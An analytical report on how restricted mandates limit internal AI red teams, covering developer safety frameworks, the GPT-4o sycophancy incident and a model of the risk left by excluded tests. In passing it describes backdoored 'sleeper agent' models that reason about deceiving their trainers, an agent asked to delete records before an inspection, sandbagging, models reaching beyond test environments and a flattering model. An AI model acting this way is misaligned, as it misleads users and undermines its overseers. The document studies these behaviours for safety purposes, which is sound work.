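# Internal red teams with restricted mandates: what happens when adversarial review is limited to uncontroversial tests

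## What an internal red team's mandate covers and how it can be restricted

An internal red team looks for failures in its own organisation's systems, plans or safety claims. AI companies use such teams to attack a model before release. Testers try to make the model give dangerous instructions or leak private data, and the developer fixes the problems they find. The organisation's leaders can let the team examine anything or limit it to tests whose results would not trouble anyone with power over the team. Someone who reads only the finished report may not be able to tell which they chose.

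Red teaming is older than computing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Computer security specialists took up the method in the 1980s. Few AI researchers had heard of it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

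### The terms

A red team attacks or challenges something to find its failures, and a blue team builds or defends it. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the terms more narrowly. Its red team members "emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's security, while the blue team defends against them and a neutral "white team" referees. AI developers use "red team" more loosely, for anyone who probes a model for harmful behaviour, whether or not they imitate a particular adversary.

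A mandate defines what the red team may examine, how, with what access, and to whom it reports. Some mandates are formal documents. In its guidance *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises*, FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, requires a test plan that sets out scope, methodology and approach. Other mandates are unwritten and exist only as a shared sense of which topics managers would prefer not to hear about.

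Scope is the part of the mandate that defines which systems, topics and claims the team may examine, and an exclusion is anything the mandate puts off limits. Rules of engagement limit methods, timing and targets within an agreed scope. Under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, they also give testers authority to carry out defined activities without asking permission again. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats scope as part of the rules of engagement, but it is useful to distinguish them because they affect the exercise differently. A rule against attacking the payment system on a Friday changes how testers work, whereas if payments are out of scope, the exercise will find no problems with them even if problems exist.

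The term "second line" comes from risk management in banks. The first line is the people who do the work and are directly responsible for its safety, and the second line is a separate internal group that reviews their work. Second-line reviewers mostly read evidence that other people produced, whereas a red team produces its own. An organisation can put its red team in either line, and the choice affects who can edit the team's report.

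### Penetration tests, audits and routine evaluations

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a defined computer system and show what an intruder could do there. In security, red teaming is broader. myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, describes it as extending the penetration test to the whole organisation's defences, including attacks that deceive staff. For AI systems, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) associates red teaming with harmful outputs and evasion of a model's policies, and penetration testing with what an adversary can exploit under a stated threat model (an account of who attacks, with what means and to what end). The paper recommends combining the two.

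According to *Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, an AI audit determines whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework". An audit can therefore miss a failure that no requirement covers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an older warning that people share less about their vulnerabilities when they mistake a red team for auditors.

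Routine evaluation runs a fixed set of questions or tasks and counts the failures, while a red team looks for failures that nobody has thought to test for yet. A red team's findings can then be used to build routine evaluations. When Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot, examples that testers found by hand became seeds for large measurement datasets, according to *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. But automated tools now send thousands of attacks and return a success rate, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such methods blur red teaming into safety benchmarking.

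AI red teaming has no settled definition. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum defined it as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure, but acknowledged in the same paper that the term lacked clarity. A year later Feffer and colleagues reviewed six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on its purpose, who should do it, or what should follow from a finding. They thought the practice useful, but said that presenting it as an answer to every regulatory concern verged on "security theater".

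Majumdar and colleagues argue that the field has become too narrow. Testers look for flaws in finished models, they say, although red teaming began as a way to challenge plans before anything was built. They want red teams to ask at the start whether the problem needs AI at all. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, treat AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity red teaming. They disagree with those who think AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own structures. A formal definition may come from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their planned specification on AI red teaming includes terminology in its scope, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*.

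How a company defines red teaming can restrict the team's mandate. If the company understands it as the search for bad outputs, the product's design and the decision to release it are out of scope without any manager having to write that down. Majumdar and colleagues make a good case that the broader meaning is the original one, but they offer no experiment showing that teams with the broader brief find more problems.

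### Six ways to restrict a mandate

A red team's mandate is restricted when its exclusions prevent the team from examining possible serious failures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) infers from existing practice that the main aim of AI red teaming is to view a system's entire "harm surface", and such exclusions conflict with that aim. A mandate can be restricted in six ways, most of which do not look like censorship.

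The most obvious way to restrict a red team's mandate is by topic. Testers may, for example, be allowed to probe a chatbot for hate speech but not for election manipulation. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from open invitations to make the model misbehave to requests to test for a single named risk. They conclude that coverage is largely a design decision and that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

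A mandate can also exclude a system. For example, testers may be allowed to attack the public chatbot but not the company's internal coding agent, which runs on the same model. Sinha and colleagues point out that real attackers ignore such boundaries and target the weakest part of a system. At Microsoft, more than 20 experts first probed GPT-4 in its raw state, and more than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the product built on it. The second group started with a list of known risks and still found new ones, which suggests that testing only the raw model would have left those risks for users to find.

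A mandate can restrict the methods testers use. For example, it may let them type prompts by hand but not retrain a copy of the model to remove its safeguards. Such limits are easy to pass off as technicalities, and some are ordinary rules of engagement. This report counts a limit as a restriction when a serious failure would show up only under the forbidden method.

Limits on time and access can also restrict a mandate without anyone forbidding a topic. If testers get two days and only the public interface to examine a system that took a year to build, a difficult topic can be formally in scope and still go untested. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, testers under time pressure kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it easily, and they left other risks alone. In the exercises the paper covers, crowd workers and volunteers had roughly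 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months.

A mandate can also restrict the conclusions testers may report. They may be allowed to say that a filter misses some requests, but not that the product is unfit for release. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues raises the possibility that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, because their interests conflict. All six exercises uncovered problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Restricted conclusions could explain this, but adequate repairs could explain it equally well, and the public reports seldom describe the repairs in enough detail to show which explanation is right.

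Finally, a mandate can limit who may read the findings, however good the testing was. For example, the head of product might receive the full report and write a one-page summary for the board. Gillespie and colleagues add that employees who test their own company's models may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaching a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy can be justified because instructions for a working attack are dangerous in the wrong hands, but this does not justify keeping the finding from the people who must decide on the release.

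### What makes a test uncontroversial

A test is uncontroversial if no possible result would cause serious legal, political, commercial or personal trouble for those who control the tester.

"Whatever it is" means that a test is not uncontroversial if one possible result would get an executive fired, even if a harmless result is overwhelmingly likely. The phrase is best read as covering only the results that the test is designed to detect, because any test could turn up something damaging by accident. Even a check of the model's spelling could reveal someone's medical records. The trouble also has to fall on the people who set the team's budget and decide whether it exists next year, so harm to the public counts only if it comes back to them. The same test can therefore be uncontroversial for a university group and highly controversial for the developer's own staff, and its status can change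 as a launch date approaches.

Uncontroversial tests can still find serious failures. Suppose testers discover early in development that a simple trick makes a model reveal other users' conversations, and engineers fix it in an afternoon. The flaw is serious, but it causes no trouble for anyone in charge. By definition, a programme made up only of such tests cannot produce a result that forces a very expensive decision, such as cancelling a launch, because that would be serious commercial trouble.

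A subject can be sensitive without producing unwelcome findings, because its sensitivity is known before any test and the findings are not. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours on a highly sensitive subject, working with biosecurity experts who tested whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. In its account in the Frontier Model Forum paper, the company warned that such risks could materialise within two or three years without countermeasures. Anthropic was evidently willing to publish that conclusion, and it would have been even easier to announce that the model was useless to an attacker.

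Conversely, a test on an uncontroversial subject can put a launch in doubt. For example, a tester might check whether a monitoring system records every command that an AI agent runs. If a fifth of the commands are missing from the log, the developer can no longer claim that it would notice misbehaviour.

A long list of sensitive topics in a red team's report is weak evidence of a free mandate, because a company can test many contested subjects without risking an unwelcome result. Such subjects are common in published work. Of the 104 papers in the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues, 69 dealt solely with harms whose definition or seriousness people disagree about, such as hate speech.

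### Three hard cases

The first example is a jailbreak test that the company expects its model to fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden. Gillespie and colleagues observe that the major AI companies often take it as given in public that their tools will sometimes produce harmful content, so one more successful jailbreak is usually no embarrassment, and it is a bonus if the model resists. The test is therefore uncontroversial, unless the company has promised a regulator that this particular safeguard holds or has made the release depend on it. In those cases the test is controversial even if the company expects the model to pass, because the definition of an uncontroversial test also covers unexpected results, and a broken promise is worse when it comes as a surprise.

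A political-bias test, which measures whether a model treats opposing parties alike, is by contrast controversial for a developer that has to deal with a large public and a government. Almost any measured lean gives one side a grievance. Even a finding of perfect balance invites a dispute about the method, since somebody had to decide which questions were neutral. Gillespie and colleagues describe critics who say that policing models leads to "woke AI" and others who regard the guardrails as theatre. A controversial test is not necessarily important for safety. The definition is based on trouble for the people in charge, and a company that drops the political-bias test may lose a good deal of information about serious failures or hardly any.

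The last case is a test of whether a model would help its own developer's leaders evade oversight. Testers might give an agent access to a simulated company mailbox and have a fictional chief executive ask it to delete records before an inspection. The test is technically ordinary. If the agent refuses, the company can boast about the result (unless its leaders wanted an agent that obeys). If it complies, the finding casts suspicion on the people who control the testers, and some of them may take even a proposal to run the test as an accusation. Because compliance would bring serious personal and perhaps legal trouble, the test is controversial even if everyone is confident that the agent will refuse. This is also the case where the people in control have the clearest interest in excluding a test, and testers who want to keep their jobs have reason to leave it out without being told.

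### The question of detection

The three cases show that trouble for the people in charge and danger to everyone else can each occur without the other. Leaving out sensitive topics probably weakens the detection of failures, since testers will miss a failure in an area they never test unless it also appears elsewhere. How much detection suffers is much harder to establish.

Simulations by Feffer, Qian and colleagues give a first indication that the choice of topic affects whether attacks succeed. Across 22,500 attacks on five target models, they used the same attacker, a language model running a standard attack method, and varied only its instructions. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model did (about 1.31). Narrower instructions had no consistent effect.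 When the instructions named one specific harm instead of the broad category, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harms to people's autonomy but rose from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harms. The simulations covered three categories of harm and used no human testers. The researchers also never instructed the attacker to avoid a topic, so the results do not measure the effect of excluding one.

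## How AI developers decide what their internal testers examine

The largest AI developers decide what to test by starting with a safety framework, a published policy that lists the catastrophes a model might contribute to and the level of ability at which the company would want stronger protections. Technical teams test new models against the list, a second group reviews their results, and executives decide whether the model goes ahead. Staff can still test a risk that isn't on the list, but no threshold in the framework would oblige anyone to act on the result. Outsiders see little of this process. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

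### Anthropic's categories

The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four categories. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and helping a well-funded team develop new ones. Another covers AI systems that are in a position to commit sabotage and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developer did not intend. The last covers AI that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

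Cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and persuasion have no category of their own. Anthropic explains that the policy concentrates on catastrophic risks and that the company handles other concerns through its Usage Policy, the rules for what customers may do with its models. Its staff still test many of those concerns. The contents list of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes child safety, self-harm, eating disorders and political bias, so the company runs at least one test that the previous section classed as controversial. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its Safeguards team also works with outside experts on topics from the Usage Policy. For the four listed categories, though, Anthropic has published thresholds and promised to assess the risk that remains after its precautions, and the policy contains no such promise for political bias.

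Some limits apply within a risk category. Anthropic's category for automated research lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields where sudden progress could be dangerous, but for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It says that ability in this field is easier to assess and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. Both reasons are sensible, but the ease of testing AI research doesn't show how dangerous a model might be in weapons development.

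Even on AI research, which was fully in scope, the evidence was thin in early 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, scoring too high for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

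In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must stop. The standard is a set of protections for models that could help people make known weapons. The change excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, whereas the standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic argued that large-scale biological misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a stolen model, and that few employees could carry out such a theft anyway. Testers who check whether the company meets this standard no longer have to act as a disloyal colleague. The changelog contains no evidence that Anthropic made the change because that role is awkward to play at work.

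Anthropic's policy leaves the choice of individual tests to staff. In October 2024 the company stopped fixing its evaluations in advance and instead required its teams to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss emerging risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Testers can now investigate a new risk as soon as they notice it, but outsiders have no fixed list that would show them when a test has been dropped without announcement.

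Testing methods can be inadequate even when no one has restricted them. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists ways it fell short of the full letter of its first policy. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques (ways to draw out a model's best performance), such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a capable model can look weak. Anthropic thought the chance of a large underestimate was low and began to track such gaps. A manager who wanted reassuring scores could have got them by leaving out the same techniques.

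### The Alignment Stress-Testing team

In January 2024 Anthropic gave a small team the job of red-teaming its alignment techniques (the methods meant to make a model behave as intended) and its evaluations, and of demonstrating by experiment how the company's strategies could fail. Evan Hubinger's *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024) announced the team, which he leads, and described this job as its "mandate from the organization". Anthropic has other red teams with other targets. A commenter in the forum thread *Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning, and Alignment Stress Testing* understood the Frontier Red Team's job as finding out what models can do, which leaves the stress-testers to examine whether the company's methods work.

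The team's first large project shows what such a mandate permits. In the "Sleeper Agents" study, researchers trained models to insert security holes into code when the models took the date to be the following year. Some of the models also reasoned in writing about how to deceive the people training them. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. If a model became deceptive in this way by accident, the developers might have no tool to correct it.

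That result was uncomfortable for a company that relies on safety training, and Anthropic published it. But the researchers had planted the flaw themselves in models built for the purpose, so the finding didn't threaten any product launch. Its publication is good evidence that the team could challenge the company's methods in public, but much weaker evidence that it could challenge a release.

Reviewing releases became part of the team's work later that year. In his October 2024 talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger explained how this worked under Anthropic's newly revised policy. Staff who ran new evaluations wrote a capability report, and staff who built protections wrote a safeguards report. The policy required internal teams to give feedback on both, and Hubinger's team, which he called a "second line of defense", was responsible for providing it. The reviewers could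 object but had no veto over the decision, which went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

Hubinger described two uses for the team's experiments. If developers learn to write convincing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), deliberately flawed models can test those arguments. If they cannot, the same models give concrete evidence of danger, which he said could support the case for pausing or for some other drastic step. A team with restrictions on its conclusions could not say this openly, let alone list it among its purposes. Two people outside the team decide whether the company would act on such a recommendation.

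### What the 2026 rewrite kept

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and described the new version's governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones, which is largely accurate for internal review. Risk Reports, which cover several models at once and appear every three to six months, replaced the earlier capability and safeguards reports. Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks for "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the feedback, and they still decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model.

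After deciding, Anthropic's executives must send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. This protects reviewers against an executive who wants to withhold their objections, but the board normally reads those objections only after the decision has been made. The only exception is when Anthropic's case relies heavily on comparison with competitors, such as the claim that its model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves.

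Neither the 2026 text nor the requirement that Hubinger described in 2024 names the Alignment Stress-Testing team. The earlier requirement referred only to internal teams with a view of the process. Anthropic could therefore assign the review to a friendlier group without amending its policy. Internal review did continue in some form after the rewrite, since METR received a draft of an internal review along with the February 2026 Risk Report. The Alignment Stress-Testing team had earlier reviewed a pilot sabotage report, which Anthropic (2025) published with the team's comments.

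The new policy changed the consequences of a bad finding more than it changed the review. Under the earlier policy, a serious finding by an internal team invoked Anthropic's commitment to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and requires Anthropic to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. Unless one of the policy's commitments to delay applies, a serious finding is now one consideration in the executives' decision.

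One of Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations comes close to the hardest case in the previous section, where a fictional chief executive asks an agent to delete records. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict the ability of every insider, explicitly including the chief executive, to get round the company's internal rules on using AI. Few companies acknowledge in writing that their own chief executive might be a threat. But the recommendation concerns controls rather than testing, it applies only above a high threshold, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own.

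To add a category to the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the trust. A tester who sees a new danger also has an easier route, because the policy's categories are only a minimum for Risk Reports and the experts who draft a report can include other threats. They must state how they chose the threats they assessed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a numbered claim in its misalignment section that the threat modelling is sufficient. The drafters therefore have to defend their coverage, and reviewers can challenge a specific claim.

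The test that fulfils a promise can also be narrower than the promise. In the policy, Anthropic promises to improve its internal red-teaming of deployment safeguards until its own testers find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) titles the corresponding goal "World-class internal red-teaming", but the goal covers only classifier guards, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. To judge its success, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. It marked the goal complete in October, ahead of schedule. The page states these limits openly, but someone who reads only the title might credit Anthropic with a much broader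 achievement.

### The lists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The other large developers use the same kind of document with different categories. The table compares Anthropic's policy (July 2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025).

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
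|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research only | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As part of "advanced autonomy" |
| Misalignment | Yes | Research only | Yes | No separate category |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Removed in April 2025 | Added in September 2025 | No |

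"Research only" is a lower tier in OpenAI's framework, for risks it studies without attaching the full set of thresholds and safeguards. That tier includes sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. A "no" means the framework has no category for the risk, though the company may well test for it elsewhere. Google DeepMind, for instance, reports on content safety separately from advanced capabilities, according to Kumari, and uses both automated tests and specialist red teams.

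Senior leaders or governance bodies control changes to the list at each company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before the company adopts them. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer and refers decisions to corporate governance bodies. None of these arrangements gives testers the power to add a category over their managers' objections.

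OpenAI is the most explicit about its reasons for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, severe, measurable, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or irreversible. Measurability matters because a threshold is of little use if scores vary for reasons nobody understands. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, gave this condition some outside support when she told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole product and then to several interacting agents.

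A company can honestly leave out a risk because it is hard to measure, but that reason is also convenient. New risks are hard to measure partly because nobody has yet paid for the tests. If a company tracks only the risks it can measure and funds tests only for those it tracks, a neglected risk can stay neglected even if nobody wants to hide it. OpenAI's research tier partly addresses this problem, provided the research gets done.

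### Persuasion and manipulation

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion, a politically sensitive subject. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The category covers models manipulative enough that someone could use them to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

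OpenAI and Google DeepMind build similar products and could read the same research, so the evidence alone cannot explain why they treated persuasion differently. They also had to decide what their safety frameworks were for. Persuasion fits OpenAI's criteria poorly because people can often notice and counter an influence campaign before the damage is permanent. Google DeepMind evidently thought that manipulation could be severe enough to list alongside cyberattacks.

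OpenAI's ban on campaigning and its investigations of misuse do not replace a test before release. The ban restricts what customers may do, and the investigations find misuse that has already begun. Neither measures how persuasive a new model is while the company can still hold it back. Persuasion, like political bias, is controversial to test, which gives a developer a motive to drop it. No public evidence shows that this motive played a part when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI's staff may still test persuasion, but the company is no longer committed to treating a high result as a matter for the framework.

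### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A developer can miss a failure even when it has excluded nothing from testing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in early May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an account of what had gone wrong.

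According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra training signal. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the influence of the signal that had limited flattery.

As part of its usual checks on the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, had experts try the model by hand, tested it for serious dangers and gave it to a small share of users to compare with the old version. The scores were good and the users in the comparison seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but this was an impression and several numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update.

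OpenAI wrote this account about its own mistake, so it deserves some caution, but it contains no sign that anyone suppressed the topic. Staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, and researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, though that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy to its release evaluations and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

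Outsiders can't tell whether a topic was forgotten or forbidden, because the report contains no result in either case. The two problems need different remedies. OpenAI could fix its omission by writing a new test, since nobody was preventing it. When a manager has ruled a topic out, the test may already exist, and the testers need permission to run it.

### Gaps inside a covered topic

A topic can also be on the list and have tests, yet still be poorly covered. Anthropic discussed this problem in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), which news outlets reported as a warning about safety scores. The paper explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on tests somebody built, and that good tests are hard to build. It deals with tests of what a model tends to do when it receives a risky request, not what it can do.

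Scoring models by counting refusals is a common mistake in safety testing. A model that declines every question about suicide would get a perfect score but fail a person in crisis. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to measure wrongful refusals alongside harmful answers. The company also warns that superficial choices, such as the order of answer options, can change a result.

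Testing with single questions misses other failures. Kumari describes a user who seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each request looks innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. A company that tested for fraud only with single questions would miss this scam, but could still truthfully report that it had covered fraud.

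Anthropic also disclosed that it had temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, after incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments during safety tests run with the normal safeguards switched off. It added live monitoring to the web-search tests that cannot run without that access. The tests themselves were dangerous, which is a better reason than most for a pause. During the pause, Anthropic learns less about how its models behave online, where many customers use them.

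The recommendations would improve almost any test, even one on a trivial subject, but they don't help a company choose which behaviour to examine. A company could follow all of them and still leave out the behaviour it would least like to find. Developers also can't yet leave that choice to a model with much confidence. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a benchmark of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, according to Kumari.

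### What outsiders cannot see

The published frameworks give the categories, the thresholds and the names of the people who decide. They do not include the instructions testers receive, the hours and access they get for each topic, the proposals for new tests that managers turned down, or how often a second-line review has changed a decision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the new Risk Reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

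Redactions remove further information from public reports. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the August 2026 Risk Report, and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude's review described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident which it ranked among the most informative about the model's alignment. The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the stated level of risk. Claude was hardly an independent reviewer of a report on its own dangers, but its review gave the public facts about the internal process that they would otherwise have lacked.

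Employees can see much more than the public. Anthropic commits to showing the complete Risk Report to at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. These readers could notice that a topic is missing. They can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy by the company, and the policy bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, the policy promised the unredacted report to all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic restricted access because some information, including information relevant to assessing risk, was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

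## Calculating what a restricted test can miss

When an organisation removes topics from a review, the protection it loses depends on how likely those topics are to contain a serious failure and how good the tests are. Combining the two in a short calculation shows which matters more, though both have to be estimated first.

### The model

An analyst can divide whatever is under review into categories, such as fraud, privacy and political bias. Before any testing, the probability that a category contains a serious failure is p. If it does and the red team tests that category, the team finds the failure with probability d, the detection rate.

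Suppose the team reports no failure. In a tested category this can happen in two ways. Either a failure is present and the team missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. Together these come to 1 − pd. The probability that a failure remains is the missed failure's share of that total:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 0.20 and d = 0.8, a clean result lowers the probability of a failure from 20% to about 4.8%. An excluded category produces no result, so its probability stays at 20%. Residual risk for the whole system is the probability that at least one category still contains a failure. It equals 1 minus the product of each category's probability of containing no failure.

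The model assumes that categories are independent, so a failure in one is not evidence about the others. It also assumes that every failure the team reports is real.

This example uses invented numbers. An organisation has eight ordinary categories and two sensitive ones, and its tests find 80% of the failures in the categories they cover. In the first column, each sensitive category is four times as likely as an ordinary one to contain a failure, while in the second, all ten are equally likely to contain one.

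| | Sensitive categories riskier | All categories equally risky |
|---|---|---|
| p in each ordinary category | 5% | 8% |
| p in each sensitive category | 20% | 8% |
| Risk of at least one failure before testing | 57.5% | 56.6% |
| After a clean full review | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| After a clean review that skips the sensitive two | 41.1% | 26.3% |
| Share of the full review's risk reduction that remains | 40% | 74% |

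In the first case, the organisation tests 80% of its categories and gets 40% of the reduction in risk. In the second, it gets 74% with the same exclusion. The expected number of failures is 0.8 in both cases, so the difference comes almost entirely from where the failures are.

Better tests of the ordinary categories barely help in the first case. Raising their detection rate from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the residual risk only from 41.1% to 38.6%, and even perfect tests would leave it at 36%. This limits what a restricted team can gain from automation. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes benchmarks on which automated attackers find more vulnerabilities than human testers, faster and more cheaply, but argues that these comparisons leave the benchmark's framing unquestioned. A faster attacker raises the detection rate d only in the categories it is assigned.

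A detection rate of 0.8 is also optimistic for rare failures. If a failure appears in a fraction r of a model's answers and testers ask n independent questions, they see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Two hundred questions will catch a failure that occurs once in 100 answers about 87% of the time, but will catch one that occurs once in 100,000 answers only about 0.2% of the time. A report can truthfully list the rarer failure as tested, even though the testing has barely reduced its risk from p.

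In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) formally derives this limit from how much a single result can change belief under a fixed testing budget. A benchmark of modest size can give good evidence of safety for harms above a certain rate, but no benchmark of feasible size can do so for rarer harms. Doubling the number of questions only halves that threshold. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, checked eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

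A restricted team also won't discover the gap by noticing that it has stopped finding new flaws. *STADS* (2018) adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from a sample, and applies it to software flaws. Its guarantee covers only flaws that the test can detect. Flaws in an excluded category never enter the sample, so the estimate can indicate that the search is nearly complete no matter how many of them exist.

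### Whether sensitive topics hide more failures

The loss therefore depends mainly on whether excluded topics are more likely than the rest to contain failures. One reason to expect this is that tested topics get repaired. Suppose all ten categories start with p = 0.20, and the team tests eight of them and fixes whatever it finds. If the repairs work, the probability of a failure in each tested category falls to 0.20 × 0.2, or 4%, before the next release. The two excluded categories remain at 20%, so after one round they are five times as likely to contain a failure as the tested ones.

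Developers may also pay less attention to subjects that could embarrass them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The researchers scored how much detail these gave on seven topics, from 0 (none) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. This probably overstates the difference, because the researchers searched for outside studies topic by topic and so mostly found studies that had something to report.

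The ten interviews in the same study give more direct evidence of motive. One person at a commercial developer said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, which suggests that developers knew how to report them and stopped.

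But developers and outsiders both gave the most consistent attention to what the study calls sensitive content, which includes hate speech and targeted violence. One interviewee described it as "heavily prioritized", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that companies test hard where a public failure would hurt their reputation and test less where the finding itself would cause trouble. If so, a topic's sensitivity alone is a poor guide to p. Reuel and colleagues scored what organisations reported, so their scores do not measure how many tests a company ran privately or how many failures remained.

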